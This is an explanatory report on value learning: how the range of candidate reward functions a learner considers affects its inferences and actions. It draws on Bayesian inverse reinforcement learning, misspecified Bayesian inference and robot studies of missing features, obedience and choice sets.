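# How the range of reward functions a value learner considers shapes what it does

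## What a value learner is, and what makes its hypothesis space broad or narrow

A value learner is an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, that does not know its goal at the start and infers it from evidence about what people want. Most artificial agents are instead given a reward function, a rule written by a designer that assigns a number to each state of the world or each action, and they search for behaviour that produces a large total. Designers often write bad reward functions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best plan is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. A value learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions, weighs them by the evidence, and acts on the result.

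A value learner's hypothesis space is the set of reward functions it considers. The designer has to choose this set before the evidence comes in, and the agent can never learn a reward function outside it. A larger set is less likely to exclude the right reward function, but the agent needs more evidence to narrow it down, and the set may contain candidates that nobody would endorse but that still influence the agent's choices.

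### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning reverses this by inferring the reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave early algorithms for the task and ran into a difficulty they call degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. To choose among them, they used a heuristic that picks the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

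Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions and update it as it watches. They also drop the requirement that the person the learner watches never make mistakes.

The term "value learner" comes from a different literature. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, considered hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people and argued that ordinary reinforcement learning would give them goals that conflict with ours. Dewey proposed replacing the agent's single utility function (a reward function that scores a whole history of events) with a pool of them. The agent rates each possible history by its average utility across the pool, weighting each function by its probability given that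 history. The designer no longer has to state the goal but must supply the pool and a rule for what counts as evidence.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the person part of the problem. In their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers now often call an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Under the older approach, a robot that inferred someone's desire for morning coffee could adopt that desire as its own. With a shared reward function, its goal is for the person to have coffee. The human also gains a reason to teach, for instance by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, which an efficient demonstration of making coffee would not include.

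How good the learned reward needs to be is a separate question. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* uses the word "ambitious" only for learning a utility function good enough that a more capable system maximising it would do better for people than they could do for themselves. Much work in inverse reinforcement learning aims only to match a human demonstrator.

The Bayesian version was long used mainly on small problems, because most methods could handle only finite sets of states or a few continuous dimensions. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to two Atari games and, for the first time, to learning from raw pixels. The same terms now appear in work on language models. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats the reward for a partly finished chain of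 reasoning as uncertain, sets a prior over a hypothesis space of rewards, and approximates the average over that space with several reward models.

### A robot with three candidates

A household robot has to carry a cup along a table. This example simplifies one in Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, where a person prefers the robot to keep cups close to the tabletop. Here the robot can choose among three routes, and it measures how quick each route is and how low the cup stays. These two measurements are features, which are measured properties of a situation from which rewards are built.

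The robot's hypothesis space contains three reward functions. Haste rewards only quickness, Care rewards only lowness, and Balance gives each a weight of one half.

| Route | Quickness | Lowness | Value under Haste | Value under Care | Value under Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Low | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before seeing any evidence, the robot gives Haste a probability of 50%, Care 30% and Balance 20%. These probabilities are its prior. The owner then guides the arm by hand along the low route. The robot's probabilities after it updates on this evidence are its posterior.

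To get from one to the other the robot needs a model of how people act on their preferences. The standard choice is the noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks better actions more often but not always:

P(action | reward) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

In a one-step choice like this one, the value of an action is its reward. In a longer task, it is the total reward that follows if the person takes the action and then behaves optimally. In this report, a higher β means a more reliable person. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best action. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the same quantity, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write λ. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by β instead of multiplying,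 so a higher β in that paper means a less reliable person.

With β = 1, an owner whose true reward was Haste would choose the low route about 4% of the time. Under Care the figure is 71%, and under Balance 27%. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior and rescales the products to sum to one:

P(reward | action) ∝ P(action | reward) × P(reward)

The products are 0.018 for Haste, 0.212 for Care and 0.055 for Balance, so the posterior is 6%, 75% and 19%. These probabilities depend a good deal on the assumed reliability, β. With β = 3 the same demonstration raises Care to 90%, and with β = 0 it leaves the prior unchanged, because the choices of a person who acts at random give no evidence about their reward function.

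### Acting on the average

Under the expected-reward rule, the robot takes the route with the highest average reward across the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Before the demonstration, the averages are 1.8 for the straight route, 1.2 for the low one and 2.0 for the middle one. The robot therefore takes the middle route, even though another route is better under Haste, the most probable candidate. After the demonstration, the averages are 0.5, 2.5 and 2.0, in the same order, so the robot takes the low route.

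There is a shorter way to get these numbers. All three candidates are linear in the features: each multiplies the features by fixed weights and adds up. Write θ for a candidate's weights and φ(a) for the features of action a, so that the reward is θ·φ(a). The features are the same whichever candidate is true, so they come outside the average:

E[θ·φ(a)] = E[θ]·φ(a)

The robot therefore acts exactly as if the average weights were its true reward function. Before the demonstration, those weights are 0.6 on quickness and 0.4 on lowness, which match none of the three candidates. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot acts on the posterior mean in this way when it faces a series of independent one-step choices.

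Ramachandran and Amir had already proved a version for tasks with many steps. For any fixed way of behaving, total reward is a linear function of the rewards in the individual states, so the same algebra applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to a robot that makes office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, an unknown number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. If every θ is equally likely, its average is 1/2, so the mixed batch has an expected worth of 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item. Then the human, who can make only two items, makes two staples. A person does that only when θ is below 1/3, so the robot's average for θ falls to 1/6. Making 90 staples now has an expected worth of 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch.

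The result holds only if the agent has nothing more to learn before it acts. Suppose one cup-carrying robot is certain of Balance and another is split evenly between Haste and Care. Their average weights are identical, so if they must act now, both take the middle route, for an expected reward of 2. If each could first ask the owner and get a truthful answer, the second robot would take whichever route is right and earn 3, while the first would gain nothing by asking.

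### A prior of zero

Bayes' rule multiplies, and this has a blunt consequence. If a candidate's prior is zero, its posterior is zero whatever the owner does.

A reward function with a very small prior can still become the most probable one, unlike a reward function the designer left out. Suppose the robot starts with Care at 0.1%, Haste at 60% and Balance at 39.9%. With β = 1, each demonstration of the low route multiplies the odds of Care against Balance by about 2.6, so after seven demonstrations the probability of Care is 65%. If the designer had left Care out, no number of demonstrations would raise its probability above zero. The robot would instead become very confident in Balance, which fits the demonstrations better than Haste does, and would choose the middle route.

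Milli and colleagues state that if the prior puts some probability on the true weights, the posterior mean converges to them as orders from the human accumulate. If the weights can vary continuously, any single setting has probability zero, so the prior must instead give some probability to every neighbourhood of the true weights. Convergence also needs evidence that distinguishes between the candidates, which behaviour alone often cannot provide because of degeneracy.

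### Four kinds of breadth

People who call one hypothesis space "broader" than another may have quite different changes in mind.

A broader hypothesis space is often one with more features. The cup-carrying robot measures only how quickly it moves and how low it holds the cup, so no amount of guidance will teach it that its owner wants the cup kept away from a laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out more generally that a designer who picks a class of functions assumes that at least one of them can represent what the person wants. But features need not stay fixed. The robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) estimates β as it goes, treats a low estimate as a sign that its features cannot explain the person's behavior, and then starts learning a new feature.

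A designer can also keep the features and allow more functions of them. A small step is to allow any pair of weights instead of three particular pairs. A larger step is to allow nonlinear functions. If an owner cares how low the cup is only when it is moving fast, that preference uses the robot's two features, but no fixed pair of weights can express it. Bobu and colleagues mention classes that range from quadratic costs to neural networks. The broad extreme for a finite problem is a table with a separate number for every action in every state, which is the general case in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For a room with 100 positions and four moves, the table has 400 unknowns, while a linear reward on two features has two.

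The range of reward sizes also makes a hypothesis space broad or narrow, though less conspicuously. Ramachandran and Amir bound every reward between −Rmax and Rmax. Raising Rmax adds no new feature, but it can change what the agent does, because the expected-reward rule averages the sizes of rewards as well as their directions. Suppose that, before the robot's first demonstration, we add a fourth candidate that resembles Care but puts a weight of 100 on lowness. If we give it a probability of 1% and shrink the other probabilities to make room, the average value of the low route rises to 4.2, against 4.0 for the middle one, and the robot takes the low route instead. A tail hypothesis is a candidate like this, with a low probability but claimed gains or losses large enough to decide the choice. A single demonstration of the straight route would all but eliminate this one, because a noisily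 rational owner with a weight of 100 on lowness would practically never choose that route. Tail hypotheses are harder to eliminate when they concern something the demonstrations never varied.

Finally, the hypothesis space may include more models of the human. Bobu and colleagues' robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β, so each hypothesis pairs a reward with a degree of reliability. The space can also include models of people who make systematic errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who heads for a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they look ahead. A robot that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the far one, or more. In tests on random decision problems and a driving task, assuming noisy rationality for everyone harmed the inference far more than the irrationalities did when the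 robot knew which one it faced.

This fourth kind interacts with the third. Multiplying all of a candidate's weights by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A robot that is unsure of both the weights and β therefore cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether the owner cares a lot but is careless, or cares a little but is careful.

Changing the weights within a fixed set of reward functions is different from all of these. Ramachandran and Amir discuss several priors for the reward in each state. Gaussian and Laplacian priors both allow every real number and differ only in how strongly they favour rewards near zero, so enough informative evidence can override the choice between them. For adventure games, they propose a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, since how much picking up the treasure is worth hardly depends on whether some door is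 locked. Their uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax sets weights that evidence can revise within those bounds, but it also restricts the set by assigning zero probability to rewards outside them.

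## Bayesian regression when every available model is wrong

When Care was not among its candidates, the cup-carrying robot became very confident in Balance. With enough data, a learner whose hypothesis space lacks the truth usually becomes nearly certain of something false. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly for learners that only make predictions.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

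Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, a 0.2 chance of heads and a 0.7 chance, and starts with even odds between them. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the odds of 0.7 against 0.2 become

(0.7⁵⁰ × 0.3⁵⁰) ÷ (0.2⁵⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰) = (0.21 ÷ 0.16)⁵⁰ ≈ 800,000

Suppose a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only two models, which it starts out thinking equally likely. One gives heads a 70% chance and the other gives it 20%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the learner favours the 70% model by about 800,000 to 1. These odds vary a lot with chance, and 45 heads would give only 11 to 1. But more tosses don't help. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, the odds are about 650 billion to 1. If the learner is then offered a bet that pays £1 on heads and costs £1.50 on tails, it expects to gain 25p a toss but loses 25p on average.

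The hypothesis of 0.7 wins because it is less wrong, in a particular sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average, over data that the truth generates, of

ln(true probability of the data ÷ probability under the hypothesis)

For the fair coin, this is 0.087 per toss for 0.7 and 0.223 for 0.2. Each toss adds the difference, 0.136 on average, to the logarithm of the odds favoring 0.7 over 0.2. A hundred tosses add about 13.6, which multiplies the odds by about 800,000.

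The same thing happens beyond coins. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even when the hypothesis space has infinitely many dimensions. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts a misspecified model with a badly chosen prior. The prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model. Jewson adds that the closest candidate can be a fragile choice. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a single observation to which a hypothesis assigns almost no probability can outweigh many that it predicted well.

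Several hypotheses may also tie for closest to the truth. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that can hold more than one candidate, and that it need not settle down within that set. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a simple example in which a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. Both are equally wrong, yet the learner is often almost certain of one of them, and chance determines which. Starting from even odds, each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of about a million to one for 0.8, and 45 heads give the same odds for 0.2. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven more than a third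 of the time.

### Adding models made the answer worse

In these examples, the posterior at least concentrates on the closest candidate when there is one. The theorems that guarantee this require stronger conditions than those for a correct model, as *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) illustrates with examples. The journal version of the regression study (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows how badly an ordinary method can do when the conditions fail.

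Linear regression models a number Y as a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus random noise. Grünwald and van Ommen gave the learner a nested series of such models, using none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance whatever the inputs were, which was false for the data. For each observation, they simulated the toss of a fair coin. On tails, they drew the 50 inputs at random and set Y to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set all the inputs and Y to zero.

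The zero points lie exactly on the line the learner is supposed to find, so they look harmless. The hypothesis space contains that line and is wrong only in how it describes the noise. The four-input model with coefficients of 0.1 is the closest candidate in KL divergence and the best at predicting Y, and the prior gives small models a good share of the probability.

The posterior nevertheless moved to models with far too many inputs. Averaged over roughly the first 100 observations, the squared error was about three times that of the best available model. The learner also underestimated the size of its errors. It eventually recovered at very large sample sizes.

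Grünwald and van Ommen then raised the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100, and recovery took far longer. When they repeated the comparison with data that fitted the noise assumption, standard Bayesian inference did very well, and the extra 50 inputs made essentially no difference. So broadening the hypothesis space slowed recovery only when the space did not contain the truth. In that case, the trend suggests that the learner would never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited. They do not prove this for regression, though Grünwald and John Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

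The cause is that a Bayesian learner predicts with the average of all its models, weighted by the posterior, and this average can predict well even when most of the models in it do not. A theorem of Andrew Barron's guarantees that the average predicts nearly as well as the closest single model, or better, when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, but it does not guarantee that the models in the average are any good. At a zero point the coefficients don't affect the prediction, because they multiply inputs of zero. A large model with a small noise variance and many poorly known coefficients therefore gives narrow predictions at the zero points and wide ones elsewhere, which fits the data. The correct four-input model cannot do this because it has a single noise level. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for the result, in which the average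 beats every single model on the logarithmic score while consisting mostly of models that predict Y badly. By about the 90th observation, the average was so far ahead that the chance of such a lead would have been below one in ten trillion if the model and prior had been right.

This cannot happen if every mixture of candidates is itself a candidate. For regression that would mean allowing noise of almost any shape, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

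This is a single constructed example, which Grünwald and van Ommen call "evilly chosen", and anyone who plotted the data would notice that half the points are at zero. But the overfitting persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little variance. Most changes of prior did not remove it, and common non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model also had severe problems. Grünwald and van Ommen also cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in temperature records from Seattle airport and air pollution data from London.

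The regression learner considered the right line but missed it because its assumption about the noise was wrong. A value learner's model of how people make mistakes has the same role as that noise assumption. If the model is wrong, the learner can miss the right reward function even when its hypothesis space includes it.

### Turning the evidence down

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

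posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner never updates its prior. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it predicts each observation from the ones before it and measures the expected loss of a single model drawn at random from the posterior. Standard Bayes would instead measure the loss of the models' averaged prediction. Averaging can't lower the loss that SafeBayes measures, so a low loss means that most of the probability is on models that predict well individually. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian methods fails because those methods favor hypercompression and pick a value near 1.

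In the experiment with the zero points, SafeBayes usually set η to about 0.4. It needed about twice as many observations as with the correct model, which is as good as one could expect when half the data carry almost no information. Raising the maximum from 50 to 100 inputs hardly affected the results. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main comparison and better in some others. η can also be set in other ways, such as by matching the spread of the posterior to how much estimates vary across repeated samples, but Jewson notes that one learning rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

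A learning rate also cannot add a missing hypothesis. With η = 0.4, 50 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 230 to 1 for the 0.7 coin instead of 800,000 to 1, but after 250 tosses with the same share of heads, the odds reach 800,000 to 1 anyway. The method helped in regression because the candidates included a good one.

### The case for large model spaces

There is a respectable argument that none of this should put anyone off large hypothesis spaces, because Bayes' rule already penalises needless flexibility. To compare whole models, a Bayesian uses the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the data over a model's prior:

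P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

Take a model with one parameter θ and a flat prior over a range of width W, so that the prior density is 1/W. Suppose the data fit well only in a narrow region of effective width w around the best value, θ̂. The integral is then roughly height times width:

P(data | M) ≈ P(data | θ̂, M) × w/W

The first term measures the best fit. The second, w/W, is the Occam factor, which penalizes the model for allowing parameter values that the data ruled out. With several parameters, the factors multiply. Each w typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, so k parameters lower the log marginal likelihood by about (k/2) ln n.

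In the coin example, one model fixes the chance of heads at 0.5, and another allows any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, both have the same best fit. For the flexible model W is 1 and w is about 0.125, so the evidence favours the fair coin by 8 to 1, even though the flexible model includes the fair coin. After 70 heads, the evidence favours the flexible model by about 430 to 1. *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor* (Murray and Ghahramani, 2005) uses another toy problem to compute the picture usually drawn to explain this effect. A model has a total probability of one to spread over all possible data sets, so a flexible model that covers more of them must give less to each.

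On this view, the learner that considered only 0.2 and 0.7 went wrong because its hypothesis space was too small. If the flexible model is added with the same prior probability as the others, then after the same 50 heads it is about 760 times as probable as 0.7, and its estimate of the bias concentrates near that of a fair coin.

MacKay (1991) applied the calculation to neural networks, to compare architectures and to decide how strongly to penalise large weights. Radford Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), considered networks with infinitely many hidden units and argued that having little data is no reason to choose a simpler model. Rasmussen and Ghahramani, in *Occam's Razor*, add that the penalty appears only sometimes, and that at other times very large models perform well. They explain that a model's complexity depends on the functions its prior favours, not on the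 machinery that implements them. A model with a thousand parameters can be simple if its prior favours smooth functions.

The argument holds when the space contains the truth. The regression experiments are good evidence for this, since 50 superfluous inputs did no harm when the noise model was correct. The argument can also hold when every model is false, provided that no mixture of them is closer to the truth than the best single model. Otherwise, the Occam factor gives little protection. By the formula above, an extra parameter lowers the log probability by about 2.3 at 100 observations, or 0.023 per observation. A parameter that captures even a slight pattern the other models miss makes up for that, whether or not it represents anything the modeller wanted to learn.

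The effect of adding hypotheses therefore depends heavily on which ones are added. Letting the noise variance depend on the inputs would have removed the fault in the regression learner's models. Adding fifty more irrelevant inputs instead gave the learner more ways to imitate the fault's effect. A richer model helps if the additions correct whatever is wrong, but a designer often does not know what that is.

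### Predicting behaviour and choosing actions

Even if a learner finds the closest candidate, that candidate is closest in KL divergence, which measures how well it predicts data. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen warn that it may not be the best candidate for another task. In linear regression with normally distributed noise, it gives the smallest squared error, but someone who cares about the absolute size of errors may need a different line, because predicting the mean of Y minimizes squared error while predicting the median minimizes absolute error. One remedy is to replace the likelihood with the loss that matters for the task. A value learner cannot easily do that, because how bad a wrong action is depends on the reward function it is trying to learn.

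A candidate reward that perfectly predicts a person's choices among some options can still favor the worst option once a new one is added. Suppose the cup-carrying robot's owner wants the cup low but never touching the table. The three original routes score 0, 3 and 2 for lowness, and on these routes the candidate Care has exactly the same values as the owner's true reward. It predicts the owner's choices among them perfectly, so its KL divergence is zero. If the robot then gets a fourth route that drags the cup along the tabletop and scores 4, Care ranks that route first, although the owner would rank it last.

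Divergence is an average over the situations that produced the data. An agent that maximises a learned reward searches all its available actions for the one with the highest value, which may be one the data don't cover. A reward that closely fits behaviour may therefore still be unsafe to maximise.

A learner's actions also affect the data it sees, so which hypothesis is least wrong can depend on what it does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that repeatedly act, observe the consequence and update by Bayes' rule, and whose actions sometimes never settle down. If the robot drags the cup, the owner will probably push the arm up, giving the robot evidence about a route it had never tried. But Haste, Care and Balance include no penalty for touching the table, so the robot can only take the push as a sign that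 its owner cares less about keeping the cup low.

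## Robots that lack a feature the person cares about

The cup-carrying robot misread its owner's push because it had no feature for touching the table. Roboticists have studied this mistake in simulations and on real robot arms. In most of their work, a broader hypothesis space means one with more features. They want to know whether it is better to give a robot too few features or too many, since a designer can rarely choose exactly the right ones.

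### Obeying an order

Milli and colleagues study a game in which, each round, a human orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot then chooses which action to take. Both receive the same reward, θ·φ(a), but only the human knows the weights θ. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. The robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next.

A robot's obedience is the probability that it carries out the order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys:

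Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can gain only by sometimes disobeying. If a robot has the right model and acts on the posterior mean, its expected advantage is never negative. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains, but the gain comes more slowly because the orders are poorer evidence.

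All this assumes that the robot's hypothesis space contains the true weights. Milli and colleagues also prove that a robot acting on an estimate of the weights carries out an order only if some weights in its hypothesis space make the ordered action best. In their example, the robot has two features, and its three actions have feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The actions are therefore worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, and the first is best if it is negative. The middle action can only tie with the others, when the sum is zero.

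A person might well want the middle action. Suppose the three actions are settings on a heater, and both features rise with the temperature. The robot can represent someone who likes the room as hot as possible or as cold as possible, but not someone who likes it mild. The robot will choose one of the other settings however often that person orders the middle one.

### Missing and surplus features

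To see how much this matters, Milli and colleagues simulated the game with ten actions per round and a true reward that depended on ten features. They drew the weights and the feature values independently from a standard normal distribution. Their robot used maximum likelihood, so it ignored any prior and acted on the weights that made the orders so far most probable.

When the robot lacked some of the ten features, it was less obedient than with the full list, and its advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. When the robot had all ten features plus irrelevant ones, it was more obedient than with the right list, and its advantage was still positive and converged to the same maximum. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

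Geometry helps explain the result if we treat each action as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. An action can be the single best one under some weights only if its point is a corner of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the points. With one feature, the ten points lie on a line and only the two ends are corners, so the robot can never follow an order to take any of the other eight actions. With nine or more features, ten randomly placed points are all corners, so some weights make each of the ten actions best. Extra features also give the robot more ways to fit the human's mistakes, which is presumably why it obeys more than it should.

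A maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order it receives if any weights make that order best, provided that the designer caps the size of the weights at a large enough value. Without a cap, there is no most likely estimate after one order, because larger weights always fit it better. Milli and colleagues use this guarantee to detect missing features. A robot that uses the posterior mean lacks the guarantee because its prior can outweigh a single order.

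The test begins with a trial period in which the robot obeys all ten orders it is given. For each order, it checks whether the maximum-likelihood weights estimated from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If its features are complete, nearly every order should pass. If too many fail, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts to act on its estimate. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

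The same geometry limits the test. A robot with nine features and ten randomly placed actions passes the test however many features it lacks, because for any single order, some set of weights makes the ordered action best. The test works well only when the robot has few features compared with its number of actions. Adding features, as Milli and colleagues advise, therefore also makes it harder to notice that one is still missing.

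### A push away from the body

An order in this game names an action, so the robot can follow it without understanding the reason. A physical correction gives less guidance. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people. Her push happens to bring the arm a little nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants it lower and moves down for the rest of the task.

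The usual learning rule makes this mistake unavoidable. Here θ holds the weights on costs, so a larger weight makes the robot try harder to keep that feature small. If a push changes the total feature values of the planned path by ΔΦ, the robot updates its weights by a small step α:

θ_new = θ − α ΔΦ

A push that reduces the distance from the table makes ΔΦ negative, so the robot raises the cost it assigns to that distance, whatever the person's reason for pushing.

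Bobu and colleagues address this by considering the person's effort. Someone who wants the arm lower can push it straight down. Pushing it mostly sideways takes more effort than needed to lower it, which suggests that she wanted something else.

To turn this into a number, write u for the push, which has k components, and |u|² for the effort it took. Write u* for the easiest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose that, among pushes with the same effect on those features, a noisily rational person chooses one with probability proportional to exp(−β|u|²). To get actual probabilities, we have to divide by the total over all such pushes. Approximating that total with a bell curve centred on u* gives

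P(u | β) ≈ C × β^(k/2) × exp(−β(|u|² − |u*|²))

where C does not depend on β. The logarithm is (k/2) ln β − β(|u|² − |u*|²) plus a constant, and its slope with respect to β is k/(2β) − (|u|² − |u*|²). Setting the slope to zero gives the most likely β:

β = k / (2(|u|² − |u*|²))

The bracket in the denominator is the wasted effort. For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. If the easiest push has an effort of 9 in some unit, a push with an effort of 10 gives a β of 3.5, and a push with an effort of 25 gives about 0.2.

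The formula does not determine how low a β is too low, so Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded how β was distributed when the robot had the relevant feature and when it did not. The robot uses these distributions to estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it has. It shrinks its update when that probability is low, and learns nothing from the push if the probability is zero.

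The calibration data came from 12 people, who each pushed a robot arm as it carried a cup. The researchers told them to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what β would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. The calculated β was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), and usually close to zero when it did not. In those cases, the pushes still changed the features the robot did know about, so a robot using the usual rule would have learned something false from them.

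In a second study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that learned from their pushes. The arm either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, it had no feature for the problem. The researchers measured regret as the gap between the feature values of the robot's path and those of the right path. When the feature was missing, regret was lower with the new method than with the usual rule (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well (p = 0.9991).

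The participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not think that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or understood them better (p = 0.46). One would expect this, because a robot that disregards a push about the angle of the cup avoids learning something false from it but still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

### When the wrong feature fits

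The longer 2020 paper by Bobu and colleagues extends the idea to full demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from a shelf to the table. The robot considered 19 ways of weighting three features (efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop) and paired each weighting with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. With β fixed, the robot would tend to become confident in the least wrong weighting, like the learner with two wrong models of a coin. When β can fall, the robot can instead treat the demonstration as noise and stay close to its prior.

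This worked in the clearest cases. When 12 people demonstrated keeping the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weighting with a high β from ten of the demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it spread its belief over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

Then the researchers moved the person so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. It did not detect that it lacked a feature, because the missing feature was correlated with one it had. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot was less confident once it had all 12 demonstrations.

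The method can also raise a false alarm. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the best path dropped to the table at once and stayed there, but people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked poor even though the robot had the right feature, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to find the right weighting. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β does not distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of how people act.

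They think the biggest limitation is that a wrong hypothesis can explain what the person does fairly well, especially in a large hypothesis space. No single demonstration can then reveal that the correct hypothesis is missing. The robot needs many demonstrations, in varied situations, before every wrong hypothesis fails to explain at least some of them.

### What the person could have done

A robot with a complete list of features can still misread people if it is wrong about which options they had. The noisily rational model compares the chosen action with all the available actions, so the robot has to assume what those were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger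 packet concludes that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this in four small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. They varied the person's real options and the options the robot assumed, with 24 pairs for each kind of error. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

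| Who has the best option | Robot's assumed options, compared with the real ones | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and robot's assumed set | Too few | 0.04 |
| Person and robot's assumed set | Too many | −0.04 |
| Person and robot's assumed set | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Robot's assumed set only | Too many | 0.23 |
| Robot's assumed set only | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the errors often did not change what the robot did. But in the last row, the worst-case regret was 24.7. In the paper's example of what can go wrong, a person can choose only between two poor routes and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot does not know about the other poor route and assumes the person could have taken several shorter routes with less lava. The person's choice is the worst of the routes the robot considers, so the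 robot infers that they enjoy both lava and long routes, when they actually dislike both.

The paper suggests assuming a large set of options, since a larger set is more likely to include everything the person can really do, which would rule out the case in the last row. The apparent benefit in the second row is weak evidence, though, because the mean of −0.04 is indistinguishable from zero with a standard deviation of 0.49 over 24 pairs.

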